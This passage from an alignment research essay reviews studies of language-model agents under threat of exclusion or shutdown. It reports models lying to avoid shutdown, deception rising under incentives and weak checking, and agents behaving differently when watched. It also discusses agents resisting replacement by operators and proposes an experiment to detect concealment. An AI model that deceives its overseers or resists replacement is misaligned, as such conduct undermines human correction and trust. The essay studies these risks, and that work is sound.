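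Each of three models played 300 games under each condition. Without a threat, none denied every object. Telling them only that a "yes" would lose the game had almost no effect. When they were told that losing meant immediate shutdown, Gemini 2.5 Flash denied every object in 27% of games and Qwen3-235B in 42%, while GPT-4o never did. A sentence in the prompt was enough to make two of the three models sometimes lie. But shutdown is a different threat from exclusion by other agents, and these models are no longer current.

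In *DecepEval*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 1,532 tasks drawn mostly from professional settings. Each task has a neutral version and a second that adds pressure, an incentive, conflicting goals, or an opportunity to deceive, such as weak checking. In one task, an editor warns the agent that missing a deadline means failure and possible replacement.

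In tasks where agents had to use software tools and report the results, the average deception rate rose from about 10% in the neutral versions to 51% in the versions with additions. All four additions increased deception in every model. Pressure had the smallest effect in seven of the nine models, while incentives had the largest in eight. These results weigh against the idea that agents deceive mainly out of fear, although the pressure in these tasks also included deadlines and penalties unrelated to replacement.

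Weak checking makes a false report less likely to be discovered, so its effect fits the hiding condition. Deception was also less common in software engineering (37%) than in medicine and the life sciences (74%). Xu and colleagues suggest this is because running a program's tests can expose a false claim about it.

Adding more reasons to deceive can make a model deceive less. Researchers took tasks that gave Claude Opus 5 an incentive to deceive, then added pressure, conflict and opportunity one after another. Deception fell from 59% to 19%, while outright refusals rose from 24% to 57%, often with a safety warning. The model may have recognised an obvious temptation. An experiment with a very blunt threat of exclusion could therefore underestimate how much an agent would lie when the threat is an ordinary part of its work.

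The experiments with votes to exclude have no control, and those with a control don't involve exclusion by other agents:

| Experiment | Role demands lying | Threat | Version without the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Among Us* | Yes, for impostors | Ejection by vote | No |
| *Mafia* | Yes, for mafia members | Elimination by vote | No |
| Game with a shared biosphere | No | Attack by neighbours | No |
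| 20 Questions | No | Shutdown | Yes |
| Professional tasks | No | Penalties, deadlines, possible replacement | Yes |

Some weaker models in the gossip experiments lied about having helped, but the experiments included no comparison where a bad reputation had no consequences. Cross and colleagues compared games with and without expulsion, but their players could see one another's contributions and so had no reason to lie about them.

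A small change to that experiment would fill the gap. Agents would contribute in private and announce what they had given, and the researchers would publish the true figure for a few agents chosen at random each round. Some groups could vote to expel members and others could not. If agents exaggerated their contributions more often in the groups that could expel members, that would show that the threat causes lying. The threat might also make agents contribute more, so the researchers would have to measure both. They could also vary the share of agents whose true figures they published, to find out whether agents switch from lying to contributing at roughly the point where hiding a low contribution no longer benefits them.

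## Coalitions and exclusion by group label

An agent can stay in a group without cooperating if the others don't find out about its defections. It can also defect openly if it has enough allies to control the vote on who gets expelled. A *coalition* is a subset of agents that coordinates its votes or partner choices against others. A coalition that coordinates votes is usually called a bloc.

### Three votes out of five

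Suppose five agents, A to E, play the public goods game described earlier, with 10 points each per round and a fund that doubles. After everyone has contributed, but before the fund is shared out, the group can expel a member with three votes. A, B and C have agreed never to vote against one another.

In the first round, A keeps its 10 points and the others give theirs, so the fund doubles from 40 points to 80. D and E vote against A, but they have only two votes. The bloc votes against D, which has done nothing wrong, and D has to leave. The table shows what each agent ends the round with:

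| | No expulsion | The group expels A | The group expels D |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A (defector)** | 26 | 10 | 30 |
| **B and C, each** | 16 | 20 | 20 |
| **D** | 16 | 20 | 0 |
| **E** | 16 | 20 | 20 |

B and C gain 4 points no matter who is expelled, because four agents then share the fund instead of five. In this round they have no financial reason to prefer expelling the defector, so even a weak pact can decide the vote.

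Sparing A lowers B and C's later earnings. If A had gone, the four remaining contributors would each get 20 points a round. With D gone and A still keeping its points, B and C each get 15. They give up 5 points a round, but nobody can expel them while the pact holds. With a discount rate of 0.9 and nothing to earn outside the group, B benefits from the pact if its chance of expulsion would otherwise be more than about 3% per round. If B could earn 10 points a round alone, the threshold would be about 9%. So the more an agent has to lose from exclusion, the more points it should be willing to give up to keep allies, including allies that cheat it.

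The bloc also breaks the cooperation condition, which depends on q − f, the difference between a defector's and a cooperator's risk of exclusion. Whether or not they cooperate, members face no risk and outsiders face the same high risk. The difference is therefore zero for everyone, and no agent has a reason to cooperate, however severe exclusion is. A shrewder bloc would expel outsiders only when they stopped contributing. The threat could then keep D and E cooperating while A benefited without contributing.

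Changing the rules helps in some ways and hurts in others:

| Rule | D, a cooperator outside the bloc | A, a defector inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Three votes | The bloc can expel D by itself | Safe if B and C both stay loyal |
| Four votes | Safe unless E joins the bloc | Safe if either B or C stays loyal |
| Three votes and proof of defection | Safe if the records are accurate | Safe if B and C both stay loyal |
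| Three votes in a secret ballot | The bloc can expel D by itself | B or C can betray A without A knowing which |

A higher threshold protects D, but A then needs only one friend instead of two. Requiring proof protects D without making A any safer, but B and C can still refuse to vote against A. Making expulsion automatic after proof would remove that choice, but it would give A a reason to hide its defections after all. A secret ballot makes it harder for the bloc to enforce its pact, but also for the group to hold anyone responsible for expelling D. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's Banishment strategy requires the group to be able to do so.

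The size of the coalition needed for expulsion also matters. The 16-player experiment by Cinyabuguma and colleagues required eight votes to expel a player, and a coalition of eight is much harder to assemble than one of three.

### Pacts on Agent Island

Language models readily form blocs when a game rewards it. In *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026), they played a game based on the television show *Survivor*. Each of the 999 games had seven players, drawn from a pool of 49 models and given anonymous names. In each of five rounds, every player chose another for a private conversation, made a speech to the whole group and cast a private vote. The player with the most votes was expelled, with ties broken at random. The five expelled players then picked the winner from the remaining two.

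One game that Murphy quotes at length contains a real version of the five-agent example. In the first round, ZJLW suggested an alliance to XTFR. They agreed not to vote against each other and to vote together against whoever gave the weakest speech. By the third round, five players were left. XTFR had agreements with both ZJLW and PXBB, and the other two, QSZX and FDDZ, had their own pact.

QSZX told the group that XTFR and PXBB were coordinating, because both had just condemned "disclosure-policing" in nearly the same words. The accusation was fair, since PXBB had said in its speech that it and XTFR had agreed on this criterion. XTFR, PXBB and ZJLW all voted against QSZX and gave the accusation as a reason. QSZX and FDDZ voted for different members of the bloc, but would have lost even if they had voted together.

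The bloc broke up once no outsiders were left. XTFR and PXBB helped expel FDDZ in the fourth round and turned on ZJLW in the fifth, even though XTFR had a pact with ZJLW. PXBB won the game. According to QSZX, PXBB had also promised not to vote against QSZX in the same round that it did.

It isn't clear that such tactics win in general. Murphy ranked models rather than tactics. The strongest player, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, won 68 of its 152 games, or 45%, when chance alone would give one in seven. A bloc helps a player survive, but the players it expels choose the winner, so ruthlessness can backfire.

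In those final votes, when the two finalists came from different companies, voters were 8.3 percentage points more likely to support a finalist from their own model's company. The difference was 15.7 points for OpenAI finalists and 3.7 points, which was not significant, for Anthropic finalists. The players knew each other only by anonymous names, so perhaps models are more easily persuaded by speeches that resemble their own.

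Agent Island has no task on which players could cooperate or defect, and a player must leave every round, however well everyone behaves. The transcripts therefore show that models can build a bloc, but not that they would build one if they could cooperate on a task instead.

### Alliances without human text

Earlier reinforcement learners, which had never seen human text, had much more trouble with alliances. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) explained why in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*. Two players may gain by cooperating against a third, but each gains even more if it accepts the other's help and gives nothing back. They call this social dilemma an *alliance dilemma*. Of 1,000 randomly generated simple three-player games, 54% contained one.

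In the game *Gifting*, three players start with five chips each. On its turn, a player gives one of its chips to another player or throws it away. Whoever ends with the most chips wins one point, and joint winners split it. If everyone throws their chips away, each player gets a third of a point. Two players that swap chips can get half a point each and leave the third with nothing.

Three independent learners quickly settled on discarding everything they had. When one of them was replaced with a program that returned every gift, another learned to give to it, and the two shut out the third player. Two learners that could sign binding contracts also excluded a third that couldn't. When all three could sign, they competed for a place in the winning pair.

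The researchers also tried fining agents for breaking contracts, instead of making breaches impossible. But an agent that is still playing at random breaks its contracts, gets fined, and learns never to sign. The researchers solved this problem by sometimes forcing agents to sign.

So to form a coalition, the learners needed a reason to trust each other as well as a motive to exclude someone. The players of Agent Island solved this problem in their first conversation, which suggests that they had learned something about alliances from human text. But the learners in Gifting were small networks that couldn't talk, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of text.

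### Factions by model name

Agents can also sort themselves into factions by a label, without making a pact. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, published in September 2026, tests this with the game described earlier in which agents win by shrinking their group. Groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents came from three to five open-weight model families, such as Gemma and Qwen, which anyone can download. They usually had 20 rounds to shrink to the size of the smallest family, and removing an agent took two thirds of the votes. Each agent sent its message and vote to two others of its choice.

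Agents could see in the prompt which family each of them belonged to in some runs, and only their individual numbers in others. To detect factions, the researchers recorded how often agents adopted the votes that others had sent them, and checked whether agents that followed one another shared a label. A score of 0 means the voting groups were unrelated to the labels, and 1 means they matched exactly. Scores in this game were between 0.55 and 0.76 with true labels and never above 0.08 without labels.

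The same comparison was run in a second game, in which the agents elected a leader. Each setting was run 50 times. Across both games, factions appeared in all 24 settings with visible labels and in none of the 12 settings without them.

Half of those 24 settings used shuffled labels, so a Qwen model might be told it was a Gemma model. The factions followed the announced families. They also matched the true families in only two settings, where the announced groupings still overlapped with the true ones after shuffling. Agents were unlikely to notice the deception, since models with a false label repeated it 78% of the time when asked which family they belonged to. Factions also formed when colours such as "teal" and "coral" replaced the family names, with scores as high as 0.95 in the removal game, so the models were not acting on opinions about particular companies' products.

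The factions lowered the groups' average success rate from 96% without labels to 81% with true ones. That average covers both games but excludes the removal game with 25 agents, which groups almost never won. In the removal game alone, success fell from 100% to 89% with nine agents and from 83% to 50% with twelve. A group of twelve with four equal families needs eight votes for its first removal, but each family has only three. The high threshold kept any one faction from purging the rest but made deadlock more likely.

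The scores measure which agents voted together, but not which were expelled. One published message suggests that labels also influenced the choice of whom to expel. In it, a GPT model that had been falsely labeled as Gemma, and believed the label, proposed removing a "Gpt" agent, which would cut that faction from three to two and leave the others at three.

The agents were designed to succeed or fail as a group, and none gained anything individually by avoiding removal. The prompt wasn't fully explicit that removed agents shared in the win, so some may still have tried to stay. But agents also split by label when electing a leader, where nobody could be removed, so they will evidently vote by label without any fear of exclusion.

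The researchers recommend hiding model families from the agents. Reputations could still form, because the agents could recognise one another by number.

### Copying the group

Labels may have had so much influence in those games because no agent lost anything by following them. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) tested the effect of such losses on 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models. Eight agents were split into two arbitrary groups, such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided 10 points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Each agent then made separate decisions of the same kind under different conditions. Chen measured favouritism as the points given to the insider minus those given to the outsider.

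When agents couldn't keep any points, a group label alone often produced strong favouritism, even in agents with no history of play. When they could keep points, the label's effect shrank in all twelve models where it had been large, from a median of about 6 points to about 2.

Agents were influenced more by what they had seen their group do. On 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, the record of ten rounds added roughly 3.5 to 8 points of favouritism, and it also affected how agents treated labelled strangers. To find out why, Chen replaced the real record with invented ones. Favouritism nearly vanished when the record showed everyone sharing equally. When it showed the agent's own group favouring the other group, agents on all 15 models did the same. Chen concludes that the agents conform to behaviour they have observed and have no fixed loyalty to their own group.

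An individual's record could override the group's. In one test, the insider had always been stingy to the agent and the outsider had always been generous. Eleven of the 15 models gave more to the outsider, and only the four smallest favoured the insider. This is encouraging for D in the five-agent example, because an agent in B's position might prefer a generous outsider to an ally that cheats it. But Chen had hidden the group labels when the agents made their decisions, so they had to infer membership from the record. When the labels were visible, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o slightly favoured the insider again. Both candidates had also dealt with the agent directly, so the test doesn't show whether agents would stand up for an outsider they knew only by reputation.

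Agents on Chirper, a social network for language models, had far more freedom to choose whom they interacted with. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analysed 7 million posts by 32,000 of these agents from April 2023 to May 2024. Agents were 1.91 times more likely to follow others whose posts resembled their own. On one measure, agents with opposing political views were more polarised than people, but on another they were much less inclined to connect only with their own side.

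The agents showed little sign of shunning bad behaviour. Those that had posted something toxic received more engagement on average than those that never had, and toxic and non-toxic agents were less separated than toxic and non-toxic people are. However, following is only a weak form of partner choice, because it needs no consent and an agent that loses followers can keep posting. The agents' similarities may also have other causes, since human users wrote their profiles and, according to *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026), the agents ran on several different models.

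### Threat, rules or habit

The rules of Agent Island are enough to explain its blocs. The group must expel someone every round and only one player can win, so making allies is good play for a person or a machine. The factions among agents with visible labels are much harder to explain this way, because their rules gave them no reason to divide and dividing made them more likely to lose.

A habit learned from human text is a better explanation there. People write constantly about teams, parties and rival houses, so a model told "you are a teal agent" may take that as a cue to side with teal. Chen argues that this can't fully explain the behaviour, because an agent that only repeated what it had read about human group loyalty would not favour the other group after seeing its own group do so. That rules out a fixed habit of favouring one's own group, but going along with one's group is also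 very common in human writing, so the learned habit could be to do whatever the group does.

There is less evidence that the threat of exclusion itself creates coalitions. The threat gives agents a motive to form them, as the five-agent example shows. Voting groups also matched labels more closely in the removal game than in the leader election, where the scores with true labels were between 0.24 and 0.53. But the games differ in other ways too. For example, agents could vote for themselves in the election.

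In the closest test, Chen gave agents a record of five further rounds in which the other group excluded, blamed and robbed theirs. This had no consistent effect on favouritism, which rose by 2.4 points on GPT-4o and fell by 2 on GPT-5.1. The result suggests that threats do not reliably produce coalitions. When a neutral third team was available, many agents gave up 3 of their 10 points to join another team, including some on models whose agents had all said they would stay.

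Agents reacted more consistently when the persecutors were two members of their own group and the rest went along with it. On 14 of the 15 models, at least 92% of the victims paid to leave. A public reprimand of the persecutors by the other members did the most to restore the victims' attachment to the group, more than an apology or the return of the stolen points. Threatened agents seem to try to leave when they can. Agents with no other group to join might turn to coalitions instead, but these experiments didn't test that.

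If agents mostly copy what they see, a coalition could spread among agents that would never have started one. GPT-6 Astra divided its points equally in almost every live game, so it had no favouritism to copy there. After reading an invented record in which each group favoured itself, it gave insiders 5.6 points more than outsiders. Claude Opus 5.5 gave insiders only 0.8 points more after reading the same kind of record, although it copied its group when the group was generous to outsiders. So models can differ in which customs they copy, and those reluctant to copy favouritism would be harder to recruit into a bloc.

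## Whether cooperation learned under threat lasts without it

A defector can stay in its group by lying or with the help of allies. An agent that cooperates throughout its training may also start defecting later, once nobody can exclude it. The last step of the hopeful argument is that the habit of cooperating will hold even then. This is hard to check because, while others are watching, an agent that cooperates only when watched behaves the same as one that would cooperate anyway.

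### What giving under threat reveals about people

In several experiments, cooperation among people collapsed in the last period, when the threat of expulsion ended. In *Exclude the bad actors or learn about the group*, Hugh-Jones and Reinstein (2014) asked whether what people give under threat at least shows who will cooperate without it. Their experiment had 150 participants in Jena, Germany.

Participants played in groups of five, and the computer formed new groups each time. Three members, the leaders, could each put up to 4 points into a fund, which grew by half before they split it. The other two members then voted to exclude one leader or nobody, and the computer carried out one of their two votes. Finally, everyone played a larger game, in which each could give up to 10 points and the members who had not been excluded shared the doubled fund. An excluded leader got 10 points. The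 group broke up after this game, so what people gave in it could not affect whether anyone excluded them.

For half of the participants, the voters saw how much each leader had given. For the other half, the voters saw the three amounts but not who had given which, so they could only exclude a leader at random.

| | Contributors revealed | Contributors anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Average gift before the vote (out of 4) | 2.42 | 2.14 |
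| Average gift in the larger game (out of 10) | 2.89 | 4.34 |
| Share of the variation in leaders' later gifts explained by their first gift | 3% | 31% |

Under the targeted threat, a leader's first gift barely predicted what she would do next, and other participants noticed. When the researchers paid them to predict one another's gifts in the larger game, their predictions late in the experiment correlated with the actual gifts at 0.52 if contributors were anonymous, but at only 0.10 if contributors were revealed.

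The payoffs gave selfish leaders a strong reason to look cooperative. With contributors revealed, leaders who gave nothing were excluded 72% of the time, those who gave 2 points 13% of the time, and those who gave all 4 points 5% of the time. Each point a leader gave lowered her own payoff by only half a point, because she got the other half back. If excluded, a selfish leader who planned to give nothing in the larger game would lose her share of the others' gifts, roughly 4.5 points. Giving 2 points lowered her payoff by 1 point but reduced her expected loss from exclusion by about 2.7 points.

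Hugh-Jones and Reinstein prove that, in their model, a first game with high enough stakes would separate selfish players from cooperative ones, because selfish players would lose too much by faking cooperation. But the stakes have to be higher when contributors are revealed than when they are anonymous. Developers face the same problem when they test an agent in front of others that can exclude it, and they will learn very little from a low-stakes test of this kind.

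The threat may also have reduced later cooperation. When contributors were revealed, gifts in the larger game fell from just under half of people's endowments to less than 15%, while in the anonymous groups they stayed above 30%. Hugh-Jones and Reinstein think the reason is trust, since many people give only if they expect others to, and a gift made under threat does not show that the giver can be trusted. So the threat could have reduced giving without making anyone more selfish. The evidence for reduced cooperation is weaker than the evidence for the loss of information, because the difference in later gifts is only marginally significant when whole sessions are compared. The anonymous groups also faced exclusion, but it did not depend on what each leader had given.

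### Language models with and without an audience

In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) had five small open-weight models play single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against strangers. They told the models either that future opponents would see their move or that it was anonymous and would leave no record. Reasoning models cooperated 11.6 percentage points more often when their move would be seen, and models without extended reasoning cooperated 3.9 points more often. Similarly, GPT-4o agents punished selfish players more often when others would find out.

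An audience therefore matters, but it can't explain most of the reasoning models' cooperation, because they still cooperated 60% of the time without information about the other player's reputation. Stronger models may not do the same. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) found that every model it tested except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time in a standard one-round prisoner's dilemma.

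Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, report an apparently much larger effect of being watched. Five agents played a public goods game, in some versions under a manager who saw every contribution and could fine or reward the players. Grok 3 contributed something in 16% of cases without a manager and in 100% with one. The paper concludes that Grok becomes fully cooperative once a manager can punish it. But agents in the managed groups could also talk to one another. In a separate test without a manager, talking raised Grok's rate from 4.5% to 95%, so the threat of punishment may have added very little.

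The same study varied who knew about the punishments. When they were public, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Grok never broke a promise to contribute. When punished agents did not know who had fined them or why, these models broke between 2% and 4.3% of their promises. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that accountability keeps models honest. However, the manager could see every contribution in both versions, so the models were no less likely to get caught. With only five runs of each version, differences this small could be due to chance.

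### Ordinary training makes models greedy

None of these models had trained with the others. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, studied what happens when language models learn by playing against copies of themselves. They trained open-weight models from several families in three two-player games:

- **A repeated prisoner's dilemma.** The game lasted ten rounds. The researchers called the moves A and B so that models would be less likely to recognise it.
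- **Split No-Comm.** Two agents divide hats, books and balls, each worth 1 or 10 points to an agent. Both say how many they want to keep, and if they claim more than there is, each gets a share in proportion to its claim.
- **Trust-and-Split.** Two agents divide coins that are worth 10 points each to one of them and 1 point to the other. Each privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the winning hand makes the coins more valuable. The agents exchange messages before making their claims.

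The agents do best together when each item goes to whoever values it more, and they take turns benefiting. With ordinary reinforcement learning, in which each agent's reward was its own payoff, every model became greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, models initially earned more than constant defectors would, then drifted towards defection. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other the truth about their hands but still claimed all the coins.

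When defecting was rewarded, these models lost whatever cooperative habits they had picked up from human text or earlier training. So even a real habit of cooperating may not survive further training in a setting without the threat.

### How Advantage Alignment changes the update

Piche and colleagues avoided this outcome in most runs by using *Advantage Alignment*, a method that takes the other player's results into account during training. An *advantage* measures how much better a game went for an agent, from a given move onwards, than comparable games did on average. Ordinary training makes a move more likely if its advantage is positive. Advantage Alignment uses this quantity instead:

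credit = A + β · γ · S · B

A is the agent's advantage in the current round, and B is its partner's. S is the sum of the agent's advantages in earlier rounds, weighted toward recent ones. γ is the discount rate, and β sets the strength of the extra term.

If the game has gone well for the agent so far, S is positive, and moves that also benefit the partner earn extra credit. If it has gone badly, perhaps because the partner was greedy, S is negative, and moves that hurt the partner earn extra credit. Agents trained this way learned something like tit-for-tat. With β set to 0, which removes the term that gives this extra credit, the agents ended up greedy in every run.

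The table shows average points per round in Trust-and-Split for three kinds of agent built on the same small model, Qwen 2.5 7B:

| | With its own kind | Against a greedy agent |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, from ordinary training | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Trained on both players' total payoff | 49.9 | 17.5 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 |

Agents trained on the total payoff cooperated almost perfectly with one another, but greedy agents exploited them badly. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment cooperated somewhat less with one another but were much harder to exploit. They were not entirely fair to the agents trained on total payoff, scoring 44.9 points against them while those agents scored 37.1.

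To test this protection further, the researchers trained new agents to earn as much as possible against an opponent that no longer learned. The new agents learned to cooperate with an Advantage Alignment agent, but they learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model running with little reasoning. Some did so by telling it that scissors beat rock, which it accepted.

Two of the eight runs in Trust-and-Split ended in greed, and all three attempts with another model, Olmo 3, broke down. The method also requires access to the other agents' rewards during training, which competing companies may not want to share.

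No agent could be excluded in these games, so retaliation was the only threat, but one result bears on whether cooperation can outlast a threat. The prisoner's dilemma ended after ten rounds, so a purely selfish agent should defect in the tenth, when nobody can retaliate afterward. If both agents had defected only in that round, they would have averaged 2.8 points per round. They averaged 2.96 out of a possible 3, so in most runs they must have cooperated to the end. The extra term in the formula helps explain this, because it depends on how earlier rounds went and not on whether another round follows. The agents may also not have kept track of which round was the last.

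### Rewarding the conduct itself

Developers could instead reward good conduct directly, whether or not other agents respond to it. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, did this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. One version penalised the agent for defecting against a player who had just cooperated, and another rewarded it with the sum of both players' payoffs. Such rewards could also make an agent unlearn a selfish strategy.

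The researchers then tested the agents on four other simple two-player games, and some of the moral strategies carried over to several of them. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games are too similar to prove that the agents learned anything general. An agent could do well in all of them by learning which of two moves tends to be the cooperative one.

*Pedagogical Games* reports a more demanding test, in which a language model was trained with moral rewards on numerical games that contained no moral language. The model then took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in interactive settings unrelated to those games, though 35% was the best result rather than a typical one. The reduction occurred only after training on repeated public goods games, not two-player games, and only when the games were of suitable difficulty for the model. The result is still encouraging for the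 last step of the hopeful argument, because it suggests that a disposition learned in a group game can affect conduct elsewhere.

A threat of exclusion may not work as well as a moral reward, which penalizes defection whether or not other agents see it. Under a threat, defecting lowers the agent's reward only if others notice, so training encourages the agent to learn when they will. This makes the agent more likely to behave differently when nobody can notice.

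### How later training wears a habit away

Cooperation can end in two ways after the threat is gone. The agent may recognise that it is safe and stop at once, or it may keep cooperating until further training teaches it to stop. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models the slower process mathematically. Its agent repeatedly chooses between completing a task and obeying a rule of conduct. The agent counts how often its environment has rewarded each choice, and chooses roughly in proportion to those counts.

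Suppose the agent has seen obedience rewarded 90 times and rule-breaking 10 times, so it breaks the rule 10% of the time. It then moves to a training environment that rewards only the task. It will break the rule about 20% of the time after 12 rounds there, and half the time after 80. An agent with ten times as much early experience would need 800 rounds to reach the halfway point, while one that remembered only its latest 100 experiences would need about 44.

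Thorough training under a threat could make cooperation last longer, but serious violations may begin long before the habit has disappeared entirely. Brennan and colleagues saw similar effects of memory in small neural networks, but caution that language models may work differently. Even so, the model is a good reason for developers to keep testing an agent's conduct after each new round of training, however well it behaved before.

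### From exclusion by peers to replacement by operators

A disposition can also carry over to situations where it is unwanted. For example, an agent averse to exclusion by its peers might resist when its operators decide to replace it.

Exclusion and replacement have a lot in common from the agent's position. In both, someone else decides that it will no longer take part, and it loses whatever it would have earned by staying. Training under exclusion also reinforces anything that keeps the agent in its group, which could include pleading, hiding mistakes and recruiting allies. All of these would also help it avoid replacement. A general aversion to exclusion extends beyond the situations in which exclusion lowers the agent's reward, and replacement is one of the most similar situations it could extend to.

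Learned avoidance is less worrying here, but it could still cause harm. If replacing the agent ended some training episodes early and the agent lost the remaining reward, it could learn to avoid replacement the same way it learned to avoid exclusion.

One objection is that exclusion and replacement differ in authority and purpose. Peers exclude an agent as a sanction, and they may be mistaken or acting as a self-interested coalition, so arguing back can be reasonable. Operators are entitled to replace an agent that has done nothing wrong, for instance because a better one is available. People understand this difference, and someone who would be miserable if her colleagues shunned her may happily hand over to a successor when her contract ends. Language models are trained on text about both situations, and developers can train them to accept their operators' decisions.

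The objection shows only that the carry-over can be avoided. A model has to learn to distinguish removal as a penalty from removal for other reasons, and it won't learn that if every removal in training is a penalty. Developers could add episodes in which an operator retires agents regardless of their conduct, without reducing their reward. Language models have sometimes behaved badly when their continued operation was threatened, as in the blackmail scenario described earlier, but that doesn't show that training under threat of exclusion would make such behaviour more common.

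Suspensions and bans can contain an agent that they fail to deter, but only if people can remove it. Training that made an agent more afraid of removal could also make it harder to remove.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained language models in a social dilemma where players could exclude one another. The nearest work uses games with secret roles. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) cites several projects that trained models to play Werewolf, in which players vote to eliminate suspects. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) describes training that rewards models for reading other players and influencing group decisions. Some players in such games have to deceive others to win, so these projects can't show whether a threat of exclusion would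 itself lead to deception.

An experiment could test whether cooperation learned under threat lasts without it by training copies of one model in four ways, with or without exclusion and with frequent or rare checks. Groups of five would play a public goods game in which each agent either keeps its 10 points or gives them to a fund that doubles. Each agent would then report what it did. Software would check each report with a probability of either 50% or 1% and publish the results.

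In the groups with exclusion, any agent that admits to keeping its points, or is caught doing so by a check, plays alone for the rest of the episode and earns 10 points per round. The agent keeps running, so exclusion isn't confounded with shutdown. Software carries out the exclusions, so coalitions can't decide who stays.

When all the others give, an agent gains 6 points by not giving, but loses 10 points in every later round if it is excluded. With a discount rate of 0.9, giving is better if the chance of detection is above about 7%. The two rates of checking are far enough from this threshold that agents should be able to learn the difference.

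The researchers should use ordinary reinforcement learning rather than Advantage Alignment, which would encourage cooperation by itself. They would also need many runs, since some are likely to fail. Eight runs for each of the four kinds of training would make 32. The longest runs by Piche and colleagues took about 56 hours on a single high-end chip, so the experiment should be affordable, even if groups of five take longer than pairs.

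After training, each agent would play unfamiliar games, such as a one-round prisoner's dilemma with a stranger. The researchers would tell it that nobody will learn its move and that it will never play again. They would also ask it to write down what it did, and say they will delete the note unread. An agent gains nothing by lying in this note, so a false note would suggest that lying has become a habit.

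The table shows what an agent should do in these tests if its training produced learned avoidance, a general aversion, or a habit of concealing defections:

| Training | Learned avoidance | General aversion | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Exclusion, 50% checked** | Defects, true note | Cooperates, true note | Defects, true note |
| **Exclusion, 1% checked** | Defects, true note | Cooperates, or defects and writes a false note | Defects, false note |
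| **No exclusion, 50% checked** | Defects, true note | Defects, true note | Defects, true note |
| **No exclusion, 1% checked** | Defects, true note | Defects, true note | Defects, occasional false note |

With exclusion and frequent checks, agents of all three kinds should cooperate during training. Only the later tests can distinguish them, as with the leaders in Jena. Concealment looks like learned avoidance in this case because checks would expose half of all lies, leaving agents little chance to form a habit of concealment.

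When training includes exclusion and checks are rare, lying is the most profitable way to stay in the group. Agents with learned avoidance should lie during training but stop when lying no longer helps them. Agents with a general aversion are harder to predict, since they might cooperate to avoid even a 1% risk or keep lying because it has kept them safe. Without exclusion, agents have less reason to lie, but a false report could still persuade the others to keep giving. The effect of the threat is therefore the difference in lying between training with exclusion and training without it, when checks are rare in both.

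An agent might cooperate in the tests out of habit rather than aversion to exclusion. To find out, researchers could use the earlier test for a general aversion and see whether each agent gives up a point to avoid moving to another group where it would earn just as much. Agents that keep the point but still cooperate in private would have the lasting habit that the hopeful argument depends on, without the fear of exclusion.

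The researchers would have to run the same tests on the untrained model. If it already gives up reward to stay in the group, it probably inherited some aversion to exclusion from human text. If it resembles the models in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, its cooperation rate in one-round games should be close to zero, so any effect of training would be easy to see. A less extreme test could measure how often agents cooperate with new partners, as *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) does.

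The researchers should also vary how convincing the promise of privacy is, as suggested earlier, in case some agents cooperate for an imagined audience.

Two additions would test for the other risks. Researchers could train the agents further on solitary tasks and repeat the tests at intervals to see how quickly any cooperation wears off. They could also tell each agent that its operator is about to replace it with a newer model, and give it a chance to interfere. If agents trained with exclusion interfered more often than those trained without it, their aversion to exclusion by peers would have spread to replacement by operators.
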